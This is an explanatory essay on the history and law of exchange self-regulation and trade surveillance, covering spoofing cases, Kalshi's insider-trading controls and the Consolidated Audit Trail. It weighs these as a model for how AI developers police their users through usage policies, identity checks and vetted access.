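# Exchange self-regulation and trade surveillance as a model for policing AI platforms

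## How exchanges came to police their own traders

A stock exchange is an organised market where people buy and sell shares in companies. A futures exchange is a market in contracts that pay out according to a later price or event, such as the price of wheat next December. In the United States, both also act as regulators. They write rules for their traders, search trading records for cheating, fine or expel the cheats, and answer to a government agency for how well they do this. A private body with this legal role is called a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO.

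Frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable AI models, now police their own users in much the same way. They publish usage policies (rules on what users may do with a model), look for people who break them, and close accounts. Few outside rules govern how they do this. Exchanges have policed their traders for two centuries, the last nine decades under federal law, so they are a natural precedent to study.

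The U.S. *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* defined an exchange as an organisation that provides "a market place or facilities for bringing together purchasers and sellers of securities", such as shares and bonds. A member of an exchange may trade there directly. A broker is in the business of trading on behalf of others. Most investors are not members, so a schoolteacher who wants ten shares sends an order to a brokerage firm that is a member, and the firm takes the order to the exchange.

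The exchange can therefore punish the firm but generally not the teacher. If the teacher looks like the guilty party, the exchange has to pass the case to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, or to another agency. The SEC described this division of labour in its 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, where it also asked the public whether the whole system still worked.

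### Three abuses

Trading starts with an order, an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares, often at a stated price. Other traders can see many of the waiting orders and read them as a sign of where the price is heading. Spoofing exploits this. Suppose a share trades at about $10.00 and a trader wants $10.05 for the 1,000 she owns. She offers them at $10.05, then enters orders to buy 50,000 at $9.98, low enough that they will probably not trade. Others see heavy demand, expect the price to rise and pay her $10.05, and she cancels her buy orders. Those orders were abusive because she never meant to buy the shares. In 2010 Congress expressly banned spoofing in futures markets.

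Wash trading fakes activity instead of demand. Suppose a man sells the same 1,000 shares back and forth between his two accounts twenty times in an afternoon. The exchange reports 20,000 shares traded and outsiders see a busy stock, but his total holdings haven't changed. The 1934 Act already banned such trades, along with prearranged pairs of matching orders, when the purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading. The rule CME Group describes in *Wash Trades* for its futures exchanges is slightly broader and includes trades entered without the intent to take on any market risk.

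Insider trading is the use of confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner or source. For example, a lawyer working on a secret takeover buys shares in the target company the day before the announcement. A stranger who overhears the lawyer on a train and buys the same shares has usually committed no offence under American law, because the stranger owes no such duty. In *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn gives a trader's duty to an employer as the typical case and reports that the same reasoning now applies to bets on elections and other events.

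None of the three abuses can be identified from a single order. Honest traders cancel orders all day and sometimes buy just before good news. The offense depends on the trader's intention, a hidden link between two accounts, or a relationship outside the market.

### From club rules to legal duty

New York's brokers set up the city's first organised stock market in 1792, and by 1820 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a constitution and detailed by-laws. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, under the constitution of 1869 the exchange's 1,060 members elected a governing committee of forty-two, which held legislative, judicial and administrative power. The committee could fine, suspend or expel a member for conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", a phrase that remained in use long afterwards. In 1888 a member asked the courts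 to review one of the exchange's decisions. New York's highest court, in *Belton v. Hatch*, likened the exchange to a private business club, which left it free to govern its members as it saw fit.

So the committee had plenty of power, but it tended to be lenient unless someone threatened the exchange itself. That leniency extended to the stock pools of the 1920s, in which a group of traders pushed up the price of a share, waited for outsiders following the ticker tape to buy, and then sold to them. By 1929 pools were routine. The NYSE's president claimed he could do little about them, and the SEC Historical Society thinks he was right, because the floor traders who dominated the governing committee saw pools as part of the business. President Hoover later asked the exchange to ban pools, but it refused.

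After the crash, then, Congress had good reason to take the job away from the exchanges. It did not do so. According to the SEC Historical Society, the people who drafted the 1934 Act never seriously considered having the government supervise exchanges day to day, on grounds of practicality. They made it unlawful to trade through an exchange that had not registered with the new SEC, with an exemption for some small ones. To register, an exchange had to sign an agreement to obey the Act and to enforce its members' obedience as far as its powers went. Its rules had to provide for expelling, suspending or disciplining members who offended against just and equitable principles of trade. They also had to declare that any wilful breach of the Act counted as such an offence. The drafters left the club's disciplinary machinery standing, in other words, and added federal law to the list of things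 it had to punish. (Richard Whitney, then president of the NYSE, told them that they were making a great mistake and that the exchange was "a perfect institution".)

Congress favored self-regulation largely because it believed that direct federal regulation of the industry's inner workings would be ruinously expensive. It also thought that trading practices were complicated enough to need insiders, and that a private body could hold its members to ethical standards stricter than any statute. In an essay on AI regulation, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, on the government's role: "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

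The 1934 Act also covered dealers who traded with one another away from any exchange, "over the counter", but it made no provision for them to regulate themselves as the exchanges did. In 1933 the dealers had formed a committee to issue a code of best practice, and in 1936 a voluntary national association replaced it. After a few years, the SEC and the leading investment bankers agreed that an association could not regulate effectively without official legal status. The Maloney Act of 1938, which part of the industry itself wanted, provided that status by letting an association of dealers register with the SEC as an SRO. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered and became the regulator of most American brokerage firms.

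For nearly forty years the SEC mostly held its power over the exchanges in reserve. Problems with floor trading at the American Stock Exchange led it to sponsor a large inquiry, the Special Study of 1961 to 1963. The study found that self-regulatory organizations naturally tend to protect their member firms, and that their policing weakens unless a vigilant government agency prods them. Congress acted on this kind of evidence in 1975. Until then an exchange only had to send the SEC a copy of a new rule after adopting it, but the 1975 amendments required the SEC to approve most new rules first. They also gave the SEC more power to rewrite an exchange's rules and review its disciplinary decisions. Congress nonetheless kept the basic design, and still thought direct government regulation on a wide scale would be ineffective.

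In 2004 the SEC concluded that self-regulation had generally worked well. The SEC supervises that system, and it gave this opinion in a document prompted by a series of failures at self-regulatory organizations. In 1996 it had brought a case against NASD over price collusion among dealers on NASD's own market, Nasdaq.

Exchanges later changed from member-owned clubs into companies with shareholders, a process called demutualisation. In November 2000 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange became the first American financial exchange to convert its memberships into shares that could be bought and sold separately from trading rights, according to its release *CME Becomes A For-Profit Corporation* (2000), carried by Mondo Visione. Nasdaq followed, as did the NYSE in March 2006. Brokers had previously judged one another, but now a company with outside shareholders was judging its own customers. The SEC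 worried that such a company might underfund its regulatory staff, or use its disciplinary process to raise money from members who ran competing trading systems. As a condition of approving the NYSE's conversion, the SEC required changes to the exchange's governance. The exchange moved its regulatory work into a not-for-profit subsidiary of about 750 people. According to the SEC Historical Society, the subsidiary's head reported only to its own board, most of whose members were independent of the exchange.

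This left two large bodies, NASD and the NYSE's subsidiary, examining many of the same brokerage firms under rulebooks that sometimes conflicted. The SEC (2007) approved a merger of the overlapping parts on July 26, 2007, and four days later the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) began work. It started with about 5,000 member firms, 666,000 registered salespeople and 3,000 staff. FINRA took over supervising brokerage firms, while the NYSE's subsidiary continued to watch trades on the NYSE. Nasdaq and two other exchanges contracted with FINRA to regulate their markets.

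### What the law requires of an exchange

An exchange has three core duties, and the first is enforcement. Under section 78s of title 15 of the U.S. Code, an exchange must make its members comply with securities law and the exchange's own rules unless it has a "reasonable justification or excuse" for not doing so. If it fails, the SEC can censure it, restrict its operations, or suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke that registration. The SEC can also remove an officer or director who neglected this duty.

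An exchange must also file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes each proposal for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this by another 45 days. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's section on *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a change counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadlines. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

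The remaining duty is to accept inspection. An exchange must keep the records the SEC prescribes, and the U.S. Code lets the SEC's examiners inspect them "at any time". An exchange must also promptly notify the SEC when it punishes a member or refuses someone access. The person affected has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can reduce a penalty it finds excessive or order the exchange to grant access.

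In return, exchanges get limited immunity from the courts against private lawsuits over their regulatory work, and a share of market data revenue. The SEC staff memorandum *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015) assesses this arrangement by comparing exchanges with alternative trading systems, which are more lightly regulated. These systems also match buyers with sellers, and they handled between 14 and 15 per cent of trading in listed shares in the first half of 2015. The law doesn't require them to police their markets, and it forbids them to exercise self-regulatory powers. Instead, they register as brokerage firms and join an SRO such as FINRA, which supervises them. Congress and the SEC thus made the duty to police trading depend on a venue's legal status, so matching buyers with sellers doesn't by itself create that duty.

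Futures exchanges have parallel duties under a different agency. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and prediction markets. The U.S. Code's section on *Designation of boards of trade as contract markets* lists the duties as "core principles" and gives each exchange reasonable discretion over how to meet them. The exchange must be able to detect, investigate and punish breaches of its rules. It must monitor trading in real time, be able to reconstruct trades accurately, keep its records for at least five years, and have a process for handling conflicts of interest. It can discipline "members or market participants", a broader group than a stock exchange can usually discipline.

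Those last two words matter on a prediction market such as Kalshi, where many customers hold accounts directly rather than through a broker. In May 2025, videos on social media appeared to show a political candidate betting on his own candidacy there. Kalshi's compliance staff contacted him the same day, according to *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), a CFTC advisory reproduced by Mondo Visione. Kalshi made that case and one other public in February 2026. According to *Prediction Market Surveillance*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, no CFTC-designated exchange had until then used its disciplinary power over alleged manipulation of an event contract, although each had an independent duty to bring such cases.

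In Europe, trading venues look for market abuse, but the state punishes it. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, venue operators must maintain systems to detect insider dealing and manipulation and must report suspicious orders to the national regulator without delay. The regulator investigates and fines, and criminal courts can hear the most serious cases. Britain kept this scheme after leaving the EU, with the Financial Conduct Authority as the regulator. European venues also have their own rulebooks, and the London Stock Exchange can discipline member firms for breaking its rules, but this is separate from punishment for market abuse. AI developers both detect and punish misuse, which is closer to the American pattern but without the government agency.

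### The same parts on an AI platform

Most parts of an exchange have a counterpart in an AI service. The developer corresponds to the exchange itself, since it runs the system, writes the usage policy and holds the records. The user, or the business that pays for access, corresponds to the trader, and closing an account corresponds to expulsion. Resellers correspond to brokers. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, and many smaller firms build products on top of a model and serve their own customers. The developer may see only a stream of requests from the reseller, much as an exchange sees a brokerage firm's orders, and may not know who typed what. The same business can be a trader when its staff use the model and a broker when its app passes on requests from strangers. FINRA examines brokers, but no equivalent body examines AI resellers.

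The analogy between exchanges and AI platforms is weak in two ways. An exchange brings outsiders together and takes no side in their trade, whereas an AI developer supplies what the user came for. The victims are different too. A spoofer cheats other traders on the same exchange, who can take their business elsewhere, so the exchange risks losing them if it ignores the spoofing. Someone who loses his savings to a fraudster with an AI-written script is often not the developer's customer. That probably weakens the commercial case for policing, though fear of bad publicity and new laws must make up some of the difference.

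People use the word "self-regulation" for two different arrangements. In one, a platform polices its users, as when the NYSE disciplines a trading firm or an AI developer bans a customer who wanted help writing malware. In the other, an industry body polices the companies, as FINRA does when it examines a brokerage firm. The Cato Institute writes that labs and lawmakers have rallied behind a "FINRA for AI", meaning an industry body that might set testing standards for models and investigate labs whose safeguards fall short. Such a body need not tell labs when to close a customer's account.

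An industry policing itself is easily confused with a platform policing its users, because for most of the NYSE's history they were the same thing. Brokers owned the exchange and sat on the committee that tried other brokers. The two jobs separated only when exchanges sold shares to outsiders and FINRA took over the supervision of firms, and they need separate evidence. How well FINRA supervises brokerage firms bears on whether AI companies could submit to a common body. It is much less relevant to whether one company can police its own paying customers, and what exchanges do with their own trading records is a better guide to that.

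Those records are far simpler than an AI developer's. An order has a few fields, such as the security, side, price, quantity, time and account, and two orders with the same entries are instructions to make the same trade. That is why Congress could in 1934 describe a prearranged trade by the size, timing and price of its two halves. It is also why software can process so many messages. Futures Fundamentals, in *Preventing Market Abuse*, puts the volume at up to 500 million a day for a typical market regulation system. A prompt, by contrast, can be anything a person can write, and a nursing student and a poisoner may use identical words to ask how a poison acts on the heart.

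Trades are also public in effect. Congress justified the 1934 Act partly on the ground that exchange prices are quoted across the country and used to set taxes and value the collateral behind bank loans. Even an anonymous trader therefore affects prices that strangers rely on. A prompt is private speech, more like a letter, and may contain a medical history or a draft lawsuit. Searching every conversation would intrude on honest people's privacy much more than searching every order on an exchange, which intrudes very little.

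Finally, no statute gives AI developers the duties of an exchange. They need no agency's approval to change a usage policy, and no general rule obliges them to enforce it or to notify anyone when they ban a user. They also lack the immunity that courts give exchanges for regulatory work. A trading firm that loses its membership can appeal to the SEC, which may order the exchange to readmit it, while a banned AI user has whatever appeal the developer offers and, failing that, an ordinary contract claim.

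## Writing the rules and checking who the user is

Traders need to be able to tell a forbidden order from a permitted one before they send it. That is hard with spoofing, because the two can look identical. The U.S. Code's section on *Prohibited transactions* bans, in futures markets, "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A farmer who offers wheat at $6 and withdraws the offer after hearing of a drought has not broken this rule, but a trader who never meant to sell has. The exchange's records of the two orders may be the same.

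Guidance from the CFTC (2013) settled some borderline questions about what counts as spoofing. Careless or reckless trading does not count, and neither does canceling an order in good faith. But the agency does not have to show that the trader was trying to manipulate the price. A single episode can be enough, and an order that partly traded can still be spoofing.

The first criminal trial shows what proof of intent can look like. For about ten weeks in 2011, Michael Coscia ran a pair of computer programs on futures exchanges. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) described one round of copper trading. Coscia offered five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices until someone paid what he was asking. He then did the reverse: he bid for five contracts at a lower price, offered 184 to make copper look plentiful, bought his five as the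 price dropped, and cancelled the rest. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that every order was real and that anyone could have traded against it. The man who wrote the programs testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, once the small order had filled, or as soon as part of a large order traded. That last condition is very hard to reconcile with wanting to trade. A compliance director from a second exchange, where Coscia had used the same programs, added that about 52 per cent of Coscia's small orders there had filled, but he had traded on only 0.5 per cent of the large ones. The jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to three years, and the appeal court upheld both the conviction and the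 sentence.

Few spoofers commission software and leave its author available to testify. The second criminal spoofing trial, in 2018, ended in an acquittal.

Proving wash trading requires showing both a link between the two sides of the trade and the deceptive purpose that the 1934 Act specifies. According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli, some courts will infer that purpose once the regulator shows that the matching was not accidental. Accidental matches do occur, because two desks at a large bank can unknowingly trade with each other on an anonymous exchange. Links can also be hidden, since two accounts in different names may belong to one person.

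Insider trading leaves even less evidence in the trading record. Because the offence requires a breach of duty, an investigator has to show what the trader knew, when he learned it, and to whom he owed the duty. An engineer who bets on his employer's next product can say he was acting on public rumours. Congress made the duty easier to establish for public officials. The U.S. Code forbids federal employees, members of Congress and court staff to trade futures for personal gain on unpublished information they got through their jobs.

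### Rules that need less proof

Exchanges add their own rules, which are easier to enforce. The main one on CME's futures markets is Rule 575, which CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) explains. Much like the statute, it bans entering an order with the intent to cancel it, but it also bans orders entered with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading. A CME Group filing, *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Certification*, added a ban on intentionally or recklessly sending messages that could disrupt the exchange's systems.

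Recklessness means conduct so far below ordinary care that the trader must almost certainly have known what they were doing. An exchange can show recklessness from order records and from how a firm tested its software. A typing error alone does not break Rule 575, but a firm that took no reasonable steps to prevent such errors may have broken it. CME Group may also punish a trader for entering an order too large to pay for if it all traded. That offence depends on how much money the trader has, and some of Coscia's large orders put as much as $50 million at risk.

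The exchange also uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal jury. It can find intent if the conduct "more likely than not" had a forbidden aim. Its staff consider the size of the order relative to the market, how long it stood, the trader's history, and many other factors. They refuse to say how long an order must stand to be safe, presumably because spoofers would then leave their orders up just long enough to qualify.

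Looser rules create uncertainty. When the CFTC was drafting its guidance on a related federal ban, the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected that "orderly" was a vague and subjective word that would invite judgments in hindsight. The agency responded by listing features of an orderly market, such as a rational relationship between one price and the next. The list helps a bit, but a trader still can't know in advance exactly which trades break the rule, and an exchange can use that uncertainty to make an example of someone.

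For wash trades, CME Group asks whether the trader "knows or reasonably should know" that the purpose of the orders was to avoid real market risk. Because of the words "reasonably should know", the exchange doesn't have to prove what the trader actually thought. The standard also applies to amateurs. FX News Group's *CME Group suspends Vietnamese retail trader for five years* describes a case about soybean futures trades in late 2023 that relied on this wording.

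Prediction markets have instead banned people based on their position. In March 2026 Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, barred users from betting on any event whose outcome they can influence, as Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reported. Kalshi announced tools the same day to stop politicians from trading on their own campaigns and athletes from trading on their own leagues, according to a briefing by the law firm Venable, *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). To apply such a rule, an exchange has to know that an account belongs to a candidate, but it doesn't have to determine what the candidate knew or intended.

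### Usage policies as rulebooks

AI developers' usage policies contain bans of all these sorts, usually without distinguishing them. OpenAI's October 2025 policies are a short list of forbidden uses, such as developing weapons, harassment and malicious cyber activity. Most of these bans depend on what the user is trying to do. Anthropic's policy, effective September 2025, covers similar uses at much greater length, with examples under each heading. Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy falls between the two and leaves the company more discretion. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

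Some bans depend only on content. All three companies forbid sexual material involving children, whatever the user's explanation. Google's ban on pornography also depends on purpose. It covers explicit material made for sexual gratification, so a reviewer may have to guess why someone wanted it. Other rules depend on who is involved. OpenAI forbids tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic asks businesses that offer such advice to consumers to have a qualified person review it.

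A vulnerability scan is a good test of these rules. A user might ask for a script that checks a list of internet addresses and reports which machines run an outdated program with a known flaw. A hospital's network administrator needs this script to find the weak machines before a criminal does, and the criminal needs the same script. Anthropic's policy depends on whether the system's owner has consented, and American computer crime law makes a similar distinction, since the main offence is access without authorisation. But consent depends on the user's relationship with the hospital, and the user can only claim it in the prompt.

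The developer can observe less than a futures exchange can. An exchange that suspects spoofing can wait to see whether the trader cancels the orders, because the cancellation happens on its own system. If a user runs a script elsewhere, the developer will probably never learn what it did. An AI agent that carries out the scan itself leaves a fuller record, but that record still won't show whether the hospital gave permission.

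AI developers have equivalents of the easier conduct rules. OpenAI and Google both ban attempts to get round their safeguards. A user who disguises a request in code after three refusals has broken that rule whatever the purpose, and the evidence is in the log. The rule can also catch curious people and security researchers, much as "orderly" can catch an honest trader. A developer can instead block dangerous material for everyone, such as detailed methods for making a virus more infectious. This requires no judgment about intent, but it also stops vaccine researchers. The developer can exempt them only by finding out who they are.

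### Knowing the customer

A traditional exchange has few customers to identify. A firm that wants to trade there directly applies for membership, shows that it has the money and staff, and agrees to the rules. Everyone else trades through a broker, which checks who they are. Federal anti-money-laundering rules require an American brokerage firm to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and to verify the customer's identity. FINRA's rules also require the firm to make a reasonable effort to learn an individual customer's occupation and employer. An exchange that sees a suspicious purchase before a takeover can't tell from the order who made it, but it can trace the order to a firm that knows the customer's name and, usually, employer.

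A prediction market that opens accounts for the public directly has no broker in between, so it must both vet its users and enforce its rules. The Washington Examiner's *Kalshi beefs up market surveillance efforts as prediction markets get more scrutiny* reports that Kalshi must check its users' identities and screen them for money laundering. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Dave McCormick have introduced a bill that would also make age verification mandatory on such markets, according to Axios' *Kalshi announces steps to keep kids off prediction market* (2026).

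A passport shows its holder's name and age, but not that the holder works at Google or is about to take part in a military raid. In 2026 prosecutors charged someone in each position over bets on Polymarket. An American soldier is accused of making more than $400,000 from secret plans to capture Venezuela's president, and a Google employee is accused of making over $1.2 million from company information. ABC News' *Kalshi says it's introducing new security measures to combat insider trading* (2026) gave both cases as background to the changes Kalshi announced on June 9. By that date the soldier had pleaded not guilty and the Google employee had not yet entered a plea.

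### Kalshi's measures of June 2026

Kalshi now scores the risk of every proposed market on six factors before listing it. One is whether the market concerns company events such as product launches. Another is whether the outcome depends on one person or a small closed group, which is riskier than a broad process or a physical measurement such as rainfall. A third concerns people who have inside information but no legal duty to keep it secret, whom insider trading law mostly doesn't cover. The others are the market's importance, its regulatory position and any link to national security. Kalshi may refuse to list a minor market with a high score.

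Where the score is high enough, customers have to state their employer before they can trade. Kalshi also put a reporting tool on every market so that traders can send tips to its surveillance staff. Traders can see one another's orders in its public order books and often notice something odd. AI platforms can't easily copy this monitoring by users, because users do not see one another's prompts.

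The employer question came from an outside committee that Kalshi had set up in February. Its members were a former Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, a Wharton professor who studies insider trading, and Lisa Pinheiro, an economist at the consulting firm Analysis Group. The committee was worried about users trading on nonpublic information. According to Analysis Group's *Managing Principal Lisa Pinheiro Featured in Wall Street Journal Article* (2026), the stated aims were to improve surveillance, help with investigations and deter misuse, and did not include keeping every insider out.

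Kalshi's announcement described screening out presumptive insiders "before a trade is ever placed", but the reporting suggests a weaker check. Sweet (2026), in *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets*, wrote that Kalshi would use the employment information only if it saw suspicious activity. Quartz (2026), citing NBC News, added that the company did not plan to cross-check the answers unless an inquiry called for it. If so, the screen can stop a Google employee who truthfully names Google on the form, but one who writes "self-employed" gets through, at least until a trade looks suspicious.

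The form is still useful because a lie on it is evidence, and a false answer is much easier to prove than a guilty state of mind. It also removes the excuse that nobody asked. Insiders whose jobs don't reveal their access are a harder problem. Tasha Mac, a fraud specialist Helling interviewed for *Kalshi's New Market Integrity Protocols are a Good Start*, pointed out that an employment check may miss personal relationships and indirect access. For example, an executive's husband could truthfully write that he is a dentist and may still have inside information.

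Later work by the committee supports asking the question only in some markets. Pinheiro and the Wharton professor, Daniel Taylor, analysed more than 500 million anonymised trades. According to Analysis Group's *Kalshi Adopts Surveillance Recommendations from Independent Committee* (2026), they found that markets with about 98 per cent of trading volume offered limited opportunities for advance access to inside information. Kalshi engaged the committee and Analysis Group employs one of its members, so it would be useful to have that figure checked independently. If it is roughly right, Kalshi can ask the question only in the markets that make up the small remaining share of trading.

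### What AI developers check

Most people can use a chatbot without proving who they are. OpenAI has offered a basic version of ChatGPT without an account since 2024, and an ordinary account usually requires little more than an email address or phone number. Age has become the main exception. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from behaviour whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and adults wrongly classified as minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document.

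Businesses face somewhat more checking. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before they can use some of its more advanced models through its programming interface. One person submits a government identity document, and the same document can't verify another organisation for 90 days. This ties the account to a person and makes it tedious to open many accounts, but it reveals little about what the organisation does. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve, such as China.

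An AI developer that sells through resellers depends on other companies to check who the users are. When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon holds its account and payment details, although Anthropic does ask new customers there to describe their intended use. If that company builds a homework app, both the company and Amazon stand between the pupils and Anthropic. The law specifies what brokers must collect from their customers, but no general rule requires the maker of a homework app to collect anything so that an AI developer can trace misuse.

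The strictest checks are in vetted-access programmes, which give approved users abilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individual security workers verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of a team. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software through Project Glasswing. The same month it opened a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work its ordinary safeguards would block.

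Access programs for biology came earlier. In 2025 OpenAI started a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offered vetted institutions a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. Anthropic allowed for similar exemptions when it began filtering biological-weapons material in May 2025.

These programmes are more like exchange membership than a broker's identity check. The developer chooses a limited number of known users and gives them privileges it can revoke. Vetting users this way solves part of the vulnerability-scan problem, because a verified employee of a security firm is much safer to trust than a stranger. But it can't establish that a system's owner has agreed to a particular scan, and a trusted employee can turn malicious or lose a password. The developer still has to watch approved users, whose mistakes may be more serious because they have stronger tools.

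### How far to go

The best argument for checking every user's identity is that a banned user can otherwise come back under another email address. The attacker in the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first. An identity check at sign-up would make this harder, though a determined person can borrow a relative's document or buy a stranger's. He can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on his own computer without an account.

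Honest users would lose the most from a universal identity check. A chatbot record attached to a name may reveal more private matters than the purchases in a brokerage record, such as a plan to leave a violent husband or report an employer. Some people will not ask about such things if they have to hand over a passport first. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs that about 70,000 users had submitted for reviews of age decisions. The World Bank has estimated that some 850 million people have no official identification, and a universal check would shut them out of a service that many others use for schoolwork and medical questions.

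Checking every user therefore seems hard to justify for ordinary chat. The case is much stronger for tools that find exploitable flaws or help design viruses, where fewer people need access and one bad user can do great harm. Kalshi applies the same logic in its risk scores. But vetting can also exclude honest people. A large security company can easily complete the application, while an independent researcher in Lagos with no employer or published work may be just as honest but have little evidence to offer.

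Developers could also divide knowledge the way exchanges and brokers do. The exchange sees the orders, the broker knows the customers' names, and they combine this information only when there is a reason to. An outside identity service could take the broker's role for an AI company. It would confirm that a user is a real adult, or a working biologist, and that the company has not banned the same person before. It would withhold the user's name unless an investigation met an agreed standard. The service would attract thieves, and someone would have to write that standard, but the developer could enforce bans without storing a name with every conversation.

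## Keeping records that can be followed across platforms

The exchanges had kept records of orders that never traded, so prosecutors could show that Coscia meant to cancel his large orders. A list of his completed trades would have shown only that he traded copper often.

An audit trail is a record that lets an investigator reconstruct each action and find the person behind it. Each entry needs the type of event, such as entering, changing, cancelling or filling an order, and the time it happened. The time matters because a cancellation a few milliseconds after a small order fills on the other side of the market is suspicious, while one that follows a news report by a minute usually isn't.

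Investigators can compare times from two firms only if the firms' clocks agree. Suppose a broker's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and an exchange's runs 50 milliseconds slow. If the broker cancels an order 30 milliseconds before a trade, the records will show the cancellation 70 milliseconds after it. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), a rule the SEC proposed in November would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep logs of the checks for three years.

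Each customer needs an identifier that stays the same across firms. Otherwise, a man who sells shares to himself through two brokers looks like two people. An order may also pass through several firms that each give it a new number, so the records have to link those numbers.

For decades American regulators had much less than this. They sent brokers questionnaires called blue sheets, after the colour of the paper, and in the late 1980s replaced them with an electronic version that is still in use. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) points out that blue sheets cover only completed trades. Because they omit cancellations, they are nearly useless against spoofing. The price-collusion case of 1996 forced NASD to build a proper record of orders, but at first only for Nasdaq shares. Combining it with other exchanges' records was slow and error-prone,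 according to the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

### One order through the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is a single database of orders and trades in American listed stocks and options across all venues. It also covers some shares that trade outside the exchanges. The exchanges and FINRA own it jointly, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it.

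Suppose a woman asks her broker to buy 500 shares at no more than $20.00. The broker numbers the order A17 and sends it to an exchange under a routing number, R5. The exchange numbers it X902. She then raises her limit to $20.05, buys 300 shares, and cancels the order for the other 200.

The broker reports that it received A17 and sent it out as R5. The exchange reports that it received R5 and renumbered it X902, then reports the price change, the purchase and the cancellation. The exchange doesn't know the number A17, but both firms have reported R5, so the CAT's software can join the two sets of entries and give the whole chain one number. If a second broker had handled the order on the way, another routing number would have provided the extra link.

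This process takes about a week. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and they learn of any errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw entries on the second day, firms must send corrections by the third, and the corrected, linked record is ready on the sixth. Regulators can request early linking, which generally takes up to 14 hours and costs roughly $8,000 to $12,000 per request. The CAT is therefore a tool for reconstructing abuse, and exchanges rely on their own systems to detect it as it happens.

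The CAT holds a code for the woman instead of her name. Her broker turns her Social Security number into a coded value, and a separate system turns that into the customer code. Since the same number always produces the same code, a regulator can follow her trading through every broker she uses without knowing who she is. To identify her, the regulator asks a broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets, and the broker has ten business days to answer. The method works less well for foreigners, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so end up with several codes.

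### Fourteen years and 830 petabytes

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell almost a thousand points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Government investigators took nearly five months to publish a full account. Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which would make the exchanges and FINRA build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. Progress was so slow that in 2020 the SEC set deadlines and limited how much of their costs the exchanges could recover from brokers if they missed those deadlines. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

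Even now, the CAT would not contain all the trading behind the flash crash. It doesn't cover futures, and the official account traced the fall to a huge sale of stock-index futures.

The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Trading had grown far more than planned. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. Professional options dealers, who revise their prices constantly, account for much of this volume. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on March 27, gives a projection of 820 to 830 petabytes of storage for 2025, against an original estimate of 29.

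The SEC cut personal data from the CAT first. The 2016 plan called for customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges erase the personal details they had already collected. The American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, had argued that collecting such details violated the constitutional right to privacy. Its president called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

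Removing the names slows investigations, because regulators now have to ask brokers for them. It also moves some of the security risk elsewhere. One commenter told the SEC that a single blue-sheet response could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. Still, a thief who breaks into the CAT no longer gets everyone's identity at once, and investigators still have the customer code, which they need to spot patterns. The exchanges have also suggested abolishing the code, but it looks worth keeping. The NYSE said it needed the code to do its job, and brokers feared getting many more individual requests without it.

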